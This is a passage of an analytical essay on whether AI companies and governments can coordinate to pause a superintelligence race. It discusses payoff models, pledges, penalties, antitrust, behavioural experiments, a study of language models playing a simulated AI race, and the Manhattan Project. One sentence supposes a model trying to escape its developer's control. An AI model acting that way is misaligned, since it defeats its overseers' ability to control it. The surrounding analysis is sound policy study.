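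The terms of an agreement may therefore be a better way to judge it than its advocates' motives. Rules that restrain the largest companies' strongest models look like safety measures, but rules that let those companies decide when a rival's model is safe look like a cartel. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether a competitor's model clears it. Exempting small firms doesn't settle whether an agreement is a cartel, since the Depression-era plan also covered only firms with at least 50 employees.

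### Pledges and inspectors

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that a market leader was offering to stop work on its most lucrative products. Tech Trenches called the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse.

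A conditional pledge that nobody enforces doesn't change the payoffs, and it does little to change beliefs because a company can make one without intending to keep it. A binding pledge can solve the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each company can sign a contract to pause that takes effect only when both have signed. If the rival doesn't sign, a company loses nothing by signing, and both get −0.45 as before. If the rival does sign, signing raises the company's payoff from −0.45 to 0. Each company therefore does best to sign, even if it doesn't trust the other at all. Parfit's conditional promises worked the same way but relied on everyone's honesty instead of a court.

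Anthropic said that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries. That makes a contract to pause much harder to complete. If five developers each independently had a 90% chance of signing, the chance that all five would sign is 59%. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. No court has power over all of them.

Outside inspectors change beliefs but not payoffs, so they can bring about a pause between selfish companies only above the critical risk of 10%.

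Inspectors also have to be independent. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators, such as METR's, employee-like access to each developer, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also points to pay, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Inspectors who earn a fifth as much as the staff beside them will eventually apply to join them, while matching those salaries would probably mean relying on money from the company's own backers. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed.

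Anthropic's own legislative proposal would address part of this, though the difference in pay would remain. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, evaluators could not have financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Licensing and liability change the payoffs directly. A licensing system forbids a company to train or release certain models without permission, and liability makes the company pay for harm it causes. In the build-or-pause game, we can treat both as a penalty F that a company pays if it builds.

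Suppose a company that builds pays a penalty F. If its rival pauses, building is worth 0.5 − F and pausing is worth 0, so pausing is better when F is above 0.5. If the rival builds, building is worth −0.45 − F and pausing is worth −1.4, so pausing is better when F is above 0.95. A penalty above 0.95 makes pausing the best choice whatever the rival does. Between 0.5 and 0.95, the game is a stag hunt, in which each company does best by matching its rival, and a higher penalty reduces how sure a selfish company needs to be that its rival will pause.

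| Penalty for building | How sure a company must be that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 0 | Certainty is not enough |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 78% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.95 or more | No assurance needed |

The general formula for the larger threshold is

F > (1 − q) × (W − L) ÷ 2

In this game, the penalty has to match what a company gains by winning rather than losing. The required penalty doesn't depend on how bad a catastrophe would be, because a second builder adds no danger. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the penalty must be above 2.85.

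These figures assume that regulators catch every company that builds. If they catch one in four, the penalty must be four times as large, or 3.8 in the basic game.

A company can't pay a fine larger than everything it owns, and Anthropic's market value is about $2 trillion, a fraction of what its leaders may hope to win. So the penalty would probably have to take some other form, such as cutting off a company's computing power or sending its executives to prison.

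The penalty also has to come in time. Courts can't award damages after an extinction, and a company that controlled a superintelligence might ignore their rulings. If only the losers of the race ever paid, the penalty would not affect a company that builds while its rival pauses, because that company always wins. Supporters of this view therefore have more reason to rely on licences, which regulators can refuse before a model exists, than on lawsuits.

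Licensing depends on the agency that enforces it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would require the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models before release. The agency could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only if the agency had enough staff to test every new model on time.

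Amodei accepts much of this argument. He has written that regulation is the most effective way to slow the industry because it covers companies that won't cooperate voluntarily. The White House Accord that leading companies signed in September 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation instead. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and President Trump called it "morally binding". Apart from any harm to its reputation, a company that breaks the accord faces the penalty in the first row of the table.

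No court can fine a country for racing to build AI, so a treaty has to rely on sanctions, threats or trust. Trust is easier to build if the treaty covers only what inspectors can see. The 1963 nuclear test ban, for example, left out underground explosions, which were hard to detect. A similar AI treaty would limit chips, data centres and large training runs. Yudkowsky and Soares want experts in these fields to help design the halt they propose. The treaty would miss improvements in algorithms, which a small team can make on unmonitored computers. Countries would have to set the limits low enough that a better algorithm couldn't make up for the lost computing power.

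### Paying for restraint

A company can also be paid to pause. In the game, a payment for pausing has the same effect as a penalty for building, so the table applies to both. Unlike a penalty, a payment comes at the public's expense, and the company has a reason to welcome it.

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) explains why such a bargain might satisfy both sides. He defines moral trade as trade made possible by the parties' different moral views. In his main example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about the world's poor. She starts giving 1% of her income to fight poverty, and he becomes a vegetarian in return. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it. Victoria could also pay people who don't care about animals to stop eating meat.

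A selfish person of average age might want to launch superintelligence after eight months, while someone who cares only about humanity's survival might want to wait 29 years. The second person could pay the first to wait longer. Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their shares to charity, so a donor could compensate the charities, rather than the founders, for losses from a pause.

In principle, the public could pay a lot to avoid catastrophe. If a year of life is worth $250,000, as in Charles Jones's work, then avoiding a 1% chance of losing 40 years is worth $100,000 to each person. Across 340 million Americans, that is $34 trillion, or about 17 times Anthropic's market value. But each citizen would rather let the others pay, so a government would have to collect the money through taxes.

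Profit sharing would reduce both the gain from winning the race and the loss from losing it. If the winner had to give the loser more than about 26% of the difference between winning and losing, a selfish company would no longer want to build if its rival paused. At 30%, it would need to be 84% sure that its rival would pause before pausing itself. At 40%, it would need to be only 42% sure, and at 50% it would have nothing to gain by racing. Some sharing already exists, since Google owns part of Anthropic. But a promise to share is worth little if the winner becomes too powerful for anyone to enforce it.

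Ord thinks the main obstacle to moral trade is trust. Each side needs to know that the other is keeping the deal, and that it wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. For the first problem, he suggests penalties, or deposits with a third party that a side loses if it cheats. A large enough deposit works even if cheating is unlikely to be caught. Ord finds the second problem much harder to solve, because Victoria can't know whether Paul was about to give up meat, and even Paul may not know. Similarly, a government can't know whether it is paying for a delay that a company had already planned. Ord expects this problem to be least serious in short deals between people who know each other's character, which doesn't describe a government and an AI company.

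Payments can also encourage the activity they are meant to stop. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Similarly, a government that paid companies to pause might encourage investors to found new ones. It would then need to pay only existing developers and forbid others to enter, which would bring back the cartel objection.

In a footnote, he raises a problem for relying on rational altruism. Under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, a person should break an unenforceable deal if doing so would not harm their reputation. A consequentialist leader who accepted payment to pause and later concluded that building would do more good would feel obliged to build. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is wrong in itself would be a safer partner. Contracts and deposits may therefore matter more with a leader moved by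 altruistic reasoning than with one who has rigid principles.

If a founder is racing to build AI in the hope of living for centuries, funding research on ageing might do more than any payment to slow the race, because the founder would then lose less by waiting.

### Who will pass the rules?

Critics say that this view only shifts the need for goodwill to leaders, who must be willing to pass the rules and obey them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". The agencies that might enforce a pause also depend increasingly on the president. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that he can dismiss FTC commissioners at will, according to Legal 500's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (2026).

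Moving the decision from companies to governments makes cooperation easier in some ways. A legislator who votes for a pause gives up much less than a founder who orders one, and a law binds all the companies in a country and stays in force after its sponsors leave office. But a government that fears losing to China will be reluctant to restrain its own companies, and no legislature has authority over both countries.

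Companies can also capture the regulators. The American Conservative predicts that as governments use AI for more of their work, including military work, they will have stronger reasons to protect the companies that supply it. Keeping company heads out of the negotiations, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, would help more with drafting the rules than with enforcing them, because an agency needs people who understand the most advanced systems, and most of them work for the companies or could earn far more there.

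American competition law creates a more immediate difficulty, because the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Judges weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead warns that they could treat a joint pause this way, since the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

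A company that decides on its own to pause has made no agreement and runs little antitrust risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend than a formal pact. A plaintiff would use the same commitments, checks and punishments that make a pact effective to prove that it exists. Safety may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

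A company that lost an antitrust suit could owe three times the damage it caused. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the law protecting joint research does not cover agreements that restrict output. In the build-or-pause game, expected damages of 0.5 for each company that joins a pact would raise the critical risk from 10% to 15%. CBS News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* that four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies six days after Amodei's September 2026 essay, alleging an illegal deal to slow down.

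Several current and former officials say AI companies need no antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying the law doesn't prohibit such work. But the official guidance they point to covers sharing technical information about cyber threats, and doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of competition experts mostly opposed an exemption but wanted clearer guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

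Felstead argues that a law ordering developers to stop at a defined level of capability would remove most of the legal problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. In June 2026 he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one. Until it does, companies face the least legal risk if each pauses on its own, but a selfish company has the least reason to pause that way.

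## What experiments show about restraint and moral appeals

Until a law orders AI companies to stop, restraint has to come from people who could profit by pressing ahead. Nobody can run a trial race to superintelligence, but economists and psychologists have paid thousands of volunteers to make similar choices on a smaller scale, where caution costs money and may achieve nothing if others aren't cautious too.

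### Does a shared threat make people cooperate?

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether fear of a common disaster is enough to make people cooperate. Thirty groups of six people played ten rounds. Each player started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund each round. If the fund reached €120, the players kept what they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

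Each player's fair share of the target was €20. The table compares what players would keep if they paid it with what they could expect if nobody paid anything.

| Chance of losing the rest | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | Half |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | One in ten |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None |

At a 90% risk of loss, even a purely selfish player should have paid a fair share if the others were paying theirs. That made the game a stag hunt, yet half the groups failed, mostly by a small amount. At a 10% risk, keeping the money was better for the whole group, as in a deadlock, so those failures are weak evidence about goodwill.

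The percentages don't carry over to AI. Restraint in this game costs €20 and a disaster costs at most €40, so the break-even risk is 50%, compared with 10% in the build-or-pause game. But groups failed half the time even when the risk was nearly double the break-even level, and companies could fail in a similar way.

A 2018 experiment, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, repeated the 90% version and then gave players unequal sums, from €20 to €60. Players who started with little paid an unfairly large share of the cost. This gives some reason to doubt that the richest company in a race would make the largest sacrifice.

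Players in these games know that €120 is enough, but AI developers have no such number. In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether people cooperate when they don't know where the danger begins. When players knew the threshold, fear of crossing it made cooperation almost certain, even if they were unsure how bad the disaster would be. Cooperation collapsed when they knew only the range in which the threshold lay.

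An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten players must raise €100 between them, or each loses €30. If nine have paid €10 each, the last player can pay €10 to save €30, so even a selfish player pays. Now suppose the amount needed could be anything from €50 to €150, with every value equally likely. Each extra euro within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 30 cents to the person who pays it and €3 to the group, so a selfish player keeps the euro. To find paying it worthwhile, a player would need to give each of the other nine players' losses about 26% of the weight they give their own.

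With these numbers, selfish players who trust each other will pay as long as the range is narrower than €30, because each euro then reduces their expected loss by more than a euro. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted such a dividing line and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around it. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, players who face an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than those who face none, though usually not enough to avoid disaster.

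The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know their safety threshold, but real developers can only guess, and their guesses differ widely. If the experiments are a guide, better evidence about where the danger starts would help cooperation more than stronger warnings about how bad the disaster would be. A government could also set its own limit, such as a cap on the size of training runs. But fear will keep companies within that limit only if they believe that even slightly exceeding it would bring disaster, and otherwise somebody has to enforce it.

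### Do people hold back for others when money is at stake?

The collective-risk game does not separate fear from goodwill, because players who pay also protect themselves. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) uses a game in which restraint helps only people who come later.

The experiment put Americans recruited online into groups of five, called generations. Each group received 100 units, and each member took between 0 and 20 of them. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next generation; otherwise, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another. Players earned 50 cents for turning up and at most $1 more from the game, so taking a fair share of 10 units instead of 20 cost them about 50 cents. Later players could not reward them for it.

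When players decided individually, 68% took 10 units or fewer. Of the 20 initial pools, 18 went on to a second generation, but only four of those still had anything in them. By the fourth generation, every pool was empty.

A minority of participants did most of the damage. If a group succeeds only when all five members hold back, and each independently has a 68% chance of doing so, the group will succeed about 15% of the time. If the group can take 50 units in total, one member who takes 20 leaves 30 for the other four, an average of 7.5 each.

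In another version, each member proposed an amount to take and everyone received the median proposal, so three restrained members could outvote two greedy ones. All 20 pools lasted to the end. A group of selfish people would have voted to take everything, so the vote worked only because most players weren't selfish.

Voting helped in two ways. It let a restrained majority decide for the group, and about 81% of groups would have had such a majority even if only 68% of players had been restrained. Players also became more restrained, with 88% proposing 10 units or fewer, and at that rate about 99% of groups have a restrained majority. Hauser and colleagues attribute this increase partly to reassurance, since nobody who votes for restraint risks being the only one to hold back.

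The pools did much worse when the vote bound only three of the five members and the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, 1.5% of those pools survived 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five. Requiring groups to give up more did less harm. Each cut of ten percentage points in the share that a group could safely take lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15 points.

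The study has held up so far. FORRT's *Cooperating with the future*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one attempt, by Camerer and colleagues in 2018, and counts it as successful. One weakness is that only about half the recruits passed the comprehension tests on the rules, and the analysis excludes the rest.

Hauser and colleagues compare their partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set binding targets for only some countries. An American pact that left out Chinese developers would have the same weakness. The experiment partly supports both those who think most leaders are decent and those who think only binding rules will hold, because a decent majority lost every pool without a binding vote and kept every pool with one. But software enforced the vote, so players couldn't break the result, and no agreement between rival countries can guarantee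 that.

People's restraint also depends on who will benefit. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025) describes two studies, with 1,393 and 1,781 participants, in which people made more sustainable choices when the benefits would go to future members of their own group and more selfish ones when they would go to outsiders. The groups in the larger study were Japan and China. American officials who imagine a future under Chinese control might be less willing to make sacrifices for it.

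*Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) found that players took more care of a pool when they had a personal stake in it, a 50% chance of inheriting what they left behind. The effect disappeared when the researchers also played the sound of people chatting. Chang and colleagues suspect the sound made the group seem larger, so players thought they had less chance of benefiting.

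Restraint also increases when people take the perspective of future generations, according to *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*. It cites an experiment by Kamijo and colleagues in which groups of three made more sustainable choices when one member was assigned to represent people not yet born. A company could give a director the same role, though one who is regularly outvoted might achieve little.

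People who will give up 50 cents may not give up thousands of dollars. In 2012, Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler studied contestants on the British television show *Golden Balls*, which ended with two people secretly choosing to split or steal a jackpot. If both chose to split, they got half each. If only one chose to steal, that person took everything, and if both did, they got nothing. The jackpots averaged more than $20,000, and about half of the contestants chose to split.

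Contestants were more generous with jackpots that looked small by the standards of the show, even when the sums were large by everyday standards. The economists called these sums "big peanuts". AI executives may judge money similarly. A $100 million safety programme can look small beside the rest of the budget, while giving up the lead does not.

Contestants seemed no more likely to split when they had reason to expect the other person to split, which is less encouraging for people who rely on goodwill and assurance. They also lost nothing by splitting with someone who stole, because stealing would have left them with nothing too. In the build-or-pause game, a player who pauses while a rival builds loses 0.95, so the share of people who would pause is probably lower than the share who split on the show. Even if half of all leaders would pause, two leaders who chose independently would both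 pause only about a quarter of the time.

### Do moral appeals work?

Ernesto Dal Bó and Pedro Dal Bó tested moral messages in a 2014 study in which players could contribute to a fund that benefited their whole group. Some players saw a message based on the golden rule. Others saw a utilitarian message about doing what is best for everyone, which is close to an appeal to rational altruism. Both messages raised contributions more than plain advice to contribute did, but the effect soon wore off unless players could also punish each other.

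The messages worked partly by changing what players expected from the rest of the group. A moral appeal that everybody hears can therefore give people some assurance that others will cooperate, as well as a motive to cooperate themselves. A private conversation with one chief executive would not provide that assurance.

Punishment seems to help groups cooperate reliably in experiments. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, repeated an earlier experiment in several laboratories. In most of them, groups whose members could reward and punish each other again did better than groups that could not. In a race to build superintelligence, though, nobody can punish a rival that has already won, so moral appeals may lose the backing of punishment just when the temptation to defect is greatest.

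The type of punishment also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm punishes a cheat by racing, which puts everyone in more danger. In a background paper for the World Bank, *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, Irwin recommends letting cooperators punish defectors while continuing to cooperate themselves. In AI, that might mean cutting off a cheat's supply of chips. Irwin also recommends promptly telling the public who is cooperating.

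Appeals don't affect everyone equally. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a game in which players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen. The messages improved results, even in groups from different cultures, because cooperative players were less likely to give up when the shared fund fell behind. Determined free riders ignored them. The researchers conclude that climate negotiators may achieve more by using existing goodwill than by trying to persuade sceptics. That advice is harder to follow in AI, where one sceptic with enough computing power could undo everyone else's restraint.

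In a field experiment published in 2018, Koichiro Ito, Takanori Ida and Makoto Tanaka randomly assigned Japanese households to receive either moral requests to save electricity at times of peak demand or higher prices at those times. The requests reduced consumption at first, lost their effect with repetition, and worked again after a long enough break. Higher prices reduced consumption by more, kept working and left households in the habit of using less electricity.

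A decisive moment might happen only once, so an appeal saved for it could have the full effect of a first request. But the people who run AI companies have already heard the warnings many times, and some of them wrote them. New and specific evidence, such as a model trying to escape its developer's control, would probably affect them more than another general appeal to protect humanity.

### An AI race in the laboratory

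In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of volunteers play rival companies developing a technology. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to £5.

In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won £2, and players who were level shared it. Payments for individual rounds were at most 5 pence.

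A winner who had chosen unsafe development risked losing all the money from the race. The chance of losing it was the share of rounds in which the winner had made that choice, multiplied by a maximum risk that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for each pair. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing the money. A player who lost the race faced no such risk.

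The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | £1.18 | £1.18 | £1.18 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | £1.22 | £0.54 | £0.14 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | £2.19 | £0.97 | £0.24 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | £2.18 | £2.06 | £1.99 |
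| Always safe | Always unsafe | £0.11 | £0.11 | £0.11 |

A player who chooses unsafe development just once against a rival who always develops safely wins the prize with little danger, even in the 90% version. The rival then has a reason to catch up. A race can therefore begin with a step that is fairly safe for the person taking it, much like the small steps in Polborn's model.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Players were not more careful at 90% than at 60%, contrary to what Domingos and Han had predicted. The higher figure at 10% is hard to interpret, because the researchers added that version later and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The effect of the maximum risk is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls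 for nationality and other differences between players.

The players' taste for risk, which the researchers measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either, but the rival's last move did. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a player would do the same were roughly twice as high.

The effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safe development, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis. That result was only just statistically significant, and not significant when the researchers left out players' opening moves. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another. The researchers had not planned these analyses, and they warn that the patterns may not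 show cause and effect.

The experiment also can't show whether altruism would slow a race. An unsafe winner risked only their own money, so a careful player was mostly protecting themselves. Domingos and Han acknowledge that many real safety failures harm other people. A better test of concern for others would be a version in which one player's recklessness could wipe out both players' earnings and those of some bystanders.

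### Language models in the same race

A month later, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the same game. The figures below show how often each chose unsafe development in the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
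| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human volunteers | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano and the volunteers had similar averages but played differently. The volunteers responded mainly to their rival's last move, while no single feature of the game predicted GPT-5.4-nano's moves well. Most of the models also kept to a narrow range of behaviour, while the volunteers varied widely, from cautious to aggressive.

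Some models responded far more strongly to risk than the volunteers did. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and hardly ever when it was 90%, which is close to the best joint plan if both sides make the same choices throughout. In a simulation of the game in which the more profitable strategies spread, players chose unsafe development 99% of the time at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%, a much sharper change than the volunteers showed.

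The researchers could also change a model's behaviour by changing how they described the executive it was playing. In the models they tested this way, replacing the most cautious description with the most risk-seeking one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company using such models to plan strategy could therefore get reckless or careful advice depending on a sentence in its instructions.

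It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues warn against treating models as substitutes for human participants, and their results are a poor guide to what human executives would do.

### From volunteers to executives and states

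The most obvious objection to these experiments is that the stakes are small, though that may not be the most serious one. Hauser and colleagues point to earlier research in which people playing online for small sums were about as generous as people playing in laboratories for roughly ten times as much. *Golden Balls* suggests that people still often cooperate when the prize is worth thousands of dollars. But no experiment can offer control of the most powerful technology in the world, and these findings may not hold for stakes that high.

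Executives are also unrepresentative of the population. People who rise to the top of a competitive industry may be less willing than the average volunteer to give up a lead, but some founders entered the industry because they were worried about AI. The 68% of players who held back in Hauser and colleagues' game is therefore a poor estimate of how many company leaders would.

Differences between versions of the same game are a better guide to how companies would behave than the percentages themselves. Companies may be more or less generous than volunteers, but either way the least restrained member of a group can do great damage unless a rule binds everyone. Uncertainty about the danger point is probably a bigger problem for executives than for volunteers, who at least all trust the same experimenter to tell them the odds.

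Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* reports that Manfred Milinski is convinced his collective-risk game captures the basic interaction at climate summits, and that ignoring the results could be "a huge mistake". He has a point about the structure of the problem, but the players in his game could only lose money they had received a few minutes earlier, while a government that signs an AI treaty may believe it is risking its country's independence.

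Executives and officials can spend months negotiating, hire inspectors and write contracts, while most volunteers in these games had only a few minutes and could not speak to each other. But executives and officials also have to answer to other people, whereas the volunteers could be generous without anyone's permission. A chief executive who gives up a lead must explain the decision to a board, and a diplomat who offers more than the other side must explain it to voters.

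## What happened with earlier dangerous technologies

Most volunteers in these experiments risked small sums, whereas earlier decisions about dangerous technologies put wars, fortunes and careers at stake. But it is hard to tell how much altruism influenced those decisions, because nobody can rerun them without the financial incentives and laws, and people who hold back for selfish reasons rarely say so.

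Voluntary restraint seems to be unusual. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for cases where private actors had coordinated to make a technology safer with little government help, and found only six that seemed somewhat similar to AI development. The table covers a wider range of cases, including some that involve governments or single companies.

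| Case | Who faced the choice | Cost of holding back | Appeal | What else was at work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of igniting the atmosphere, 1942–45 | Leaders of the Manhattan Project | Perhaps the war | Humanity's survival | Calculations that put the danger near zero | They built and tested the bomb |
| Joseph Rotblat, 1944 | One physicist | His post and his reputation | His own conscience | Germany had dropped out of the race | He left and the project continued |
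| Franck Report, 1945 | The US government | Perhaps a longer war | Avoiding an arms race | The war with Japan | The US bombed two cities |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The US and the Soviet Union | A monopoly for one, a bomb of its own for the other | Survival of both | Distrust and a dispute over inspection | No agreement |
| Frank Statement, 1954 | American cigarette makers | Much of their business | Customers' health | Fear of losing sales | They kept selling and disputed the danger |
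| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | The US, the Soviet Union and Britain | Little, since underground tests stayed legal | Ending radioactive fallout | Tests above ground were easy to detect | Testing moved underground |
| Recombinant-DNA pause, 1974–75 | Molecular biologists | Months of research | Public safety | Fear of outside regulation and lawsuits | The pause held until scientists agreed on rules |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals, 1986–88 | DuPont | A business worth 2% of sales | Protecting the ozone layer | Threat of regulation, hope of selling substitutes | A treaty, then a phase-out |
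| Responsible Care, from 1989 | American chemical companies | The expense of cutting pollution | Responsibility to the public | No penalties or outside inspectors | Members did no better than other companies |

Rotblat is the only person in the table who plainly acted against his own interest for the sake of others. The biologists also gave something up, but they had selfish reasons too. Self-interest or law explains the remaining cases at least as well as altruism does, including the ozone treaty, the greatest success.

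### A limit of three in a million

By 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb saw that the heat of its explosion might start a fusion reaction that would spread through the air or the oceans and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote in a memoir quoted by Polborn that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. He reportedly decided to stop the project if calculations put the chance of disaster above about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued.

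By the critical-risk formula, a person with Compton's limit must think a catastrophe is about 333,000 times as bad as winning is good, compared with the nine times assumed in the build-or-pause game. The limit is about 33,000 times smaller than 10%, the low end of Amodei's estimate of the risk from AI as a whole. Polborn compares the two situations directly because in both, rivals compete for a decisive advantage from a technology that might destroy them all.

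Compton never had to give anything up to keep to his limit, though, because the calculated risk was low enough for him to continue. The number is also uncertain. A 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck made it widely known, and Nautilus gives her figure as three in a million, while Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million. Hans Bethe, who led theoretical physics at the Los Alamos laboratory, told Horgan it had never occurred to him that the test would set the atmosphere on fire. In a technical report quoted in *Forestalling atmospheric ignition*, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski concluded that no self-sustaining reaction was likely at any temperature.

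Polborn calls such a precise limit "pure fantasy" because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. A later hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium was nearly inert. Polborn suggests that a realistic estimate of the danger might have been 1%, in which case Compton's rule would have stopped the project.

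Bunk's *How do you end up nervously joking about maybe ending the world?* argues that decent and careful people took any risk of ending the world largely because they believed they were in a race. That belief explains the early work on the atomic bomb better than it explains the first test, in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

The fear may have had more effect in Berlin. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control. Hitler disliked the possibility that the earth under his rule might be "transformed into a glowing star", and Speer thought this contributed to the decision not to pursue a bomb. If Speer is right, the wish to survive helped restrain a leader who was not an altruist. But his account is self-serving in places, and Germany also had practical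 reasons to give up a slow, expensive project during a war.

### Scientists who objected

Joseph Rotblat, who had worked on Britain's bomb project, went to Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb. Miller (2005), in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, quotes his reasoning that the Allies needed a bomb only to threaten retaliation. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project long before, and he resigned. *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying he had been "very unhappy" with the work for some time, but had stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut.

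Leaving the Manhattan Project was hard for Joseph Rotblat. According to *Rotblat* (2009), security officials had a thick dossier that portrayed him as a spy, his belongings disappeared on the train journey, and he was not free to tell his colleagues why he was going. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize half a century later, but could hardly have expected that in 1944. In *Retrospective*, Holdren describes him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

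Rotblat left only once he knew that the rival had stopped, as a moderately altruistic player would in the build-or-pause game. He later recalled that other scientists with doubts stayed, most often because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared damaging their careers.

Scientists in Chicago tried to influence the government instead. In June 1945 a committee led by the physicist James Franck urged the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning, and proposed demonstrating it to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. The Franck Report appealed mostly to America's long-term interest. It warned that a surprise attack would turn world opinion against the United States, start an arms race and make international control harder to achieve.

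Officials asked four senior scientists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, whether a demonstration could end the war. They answered that they could propose none likely to do so and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima less than two months later. Franck's committee was right about the arms race, but it had asked leaders to give up an immediate advantage in war for a benefit that depended on how other countries would behave years later.

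### One treaty that failed and one that held

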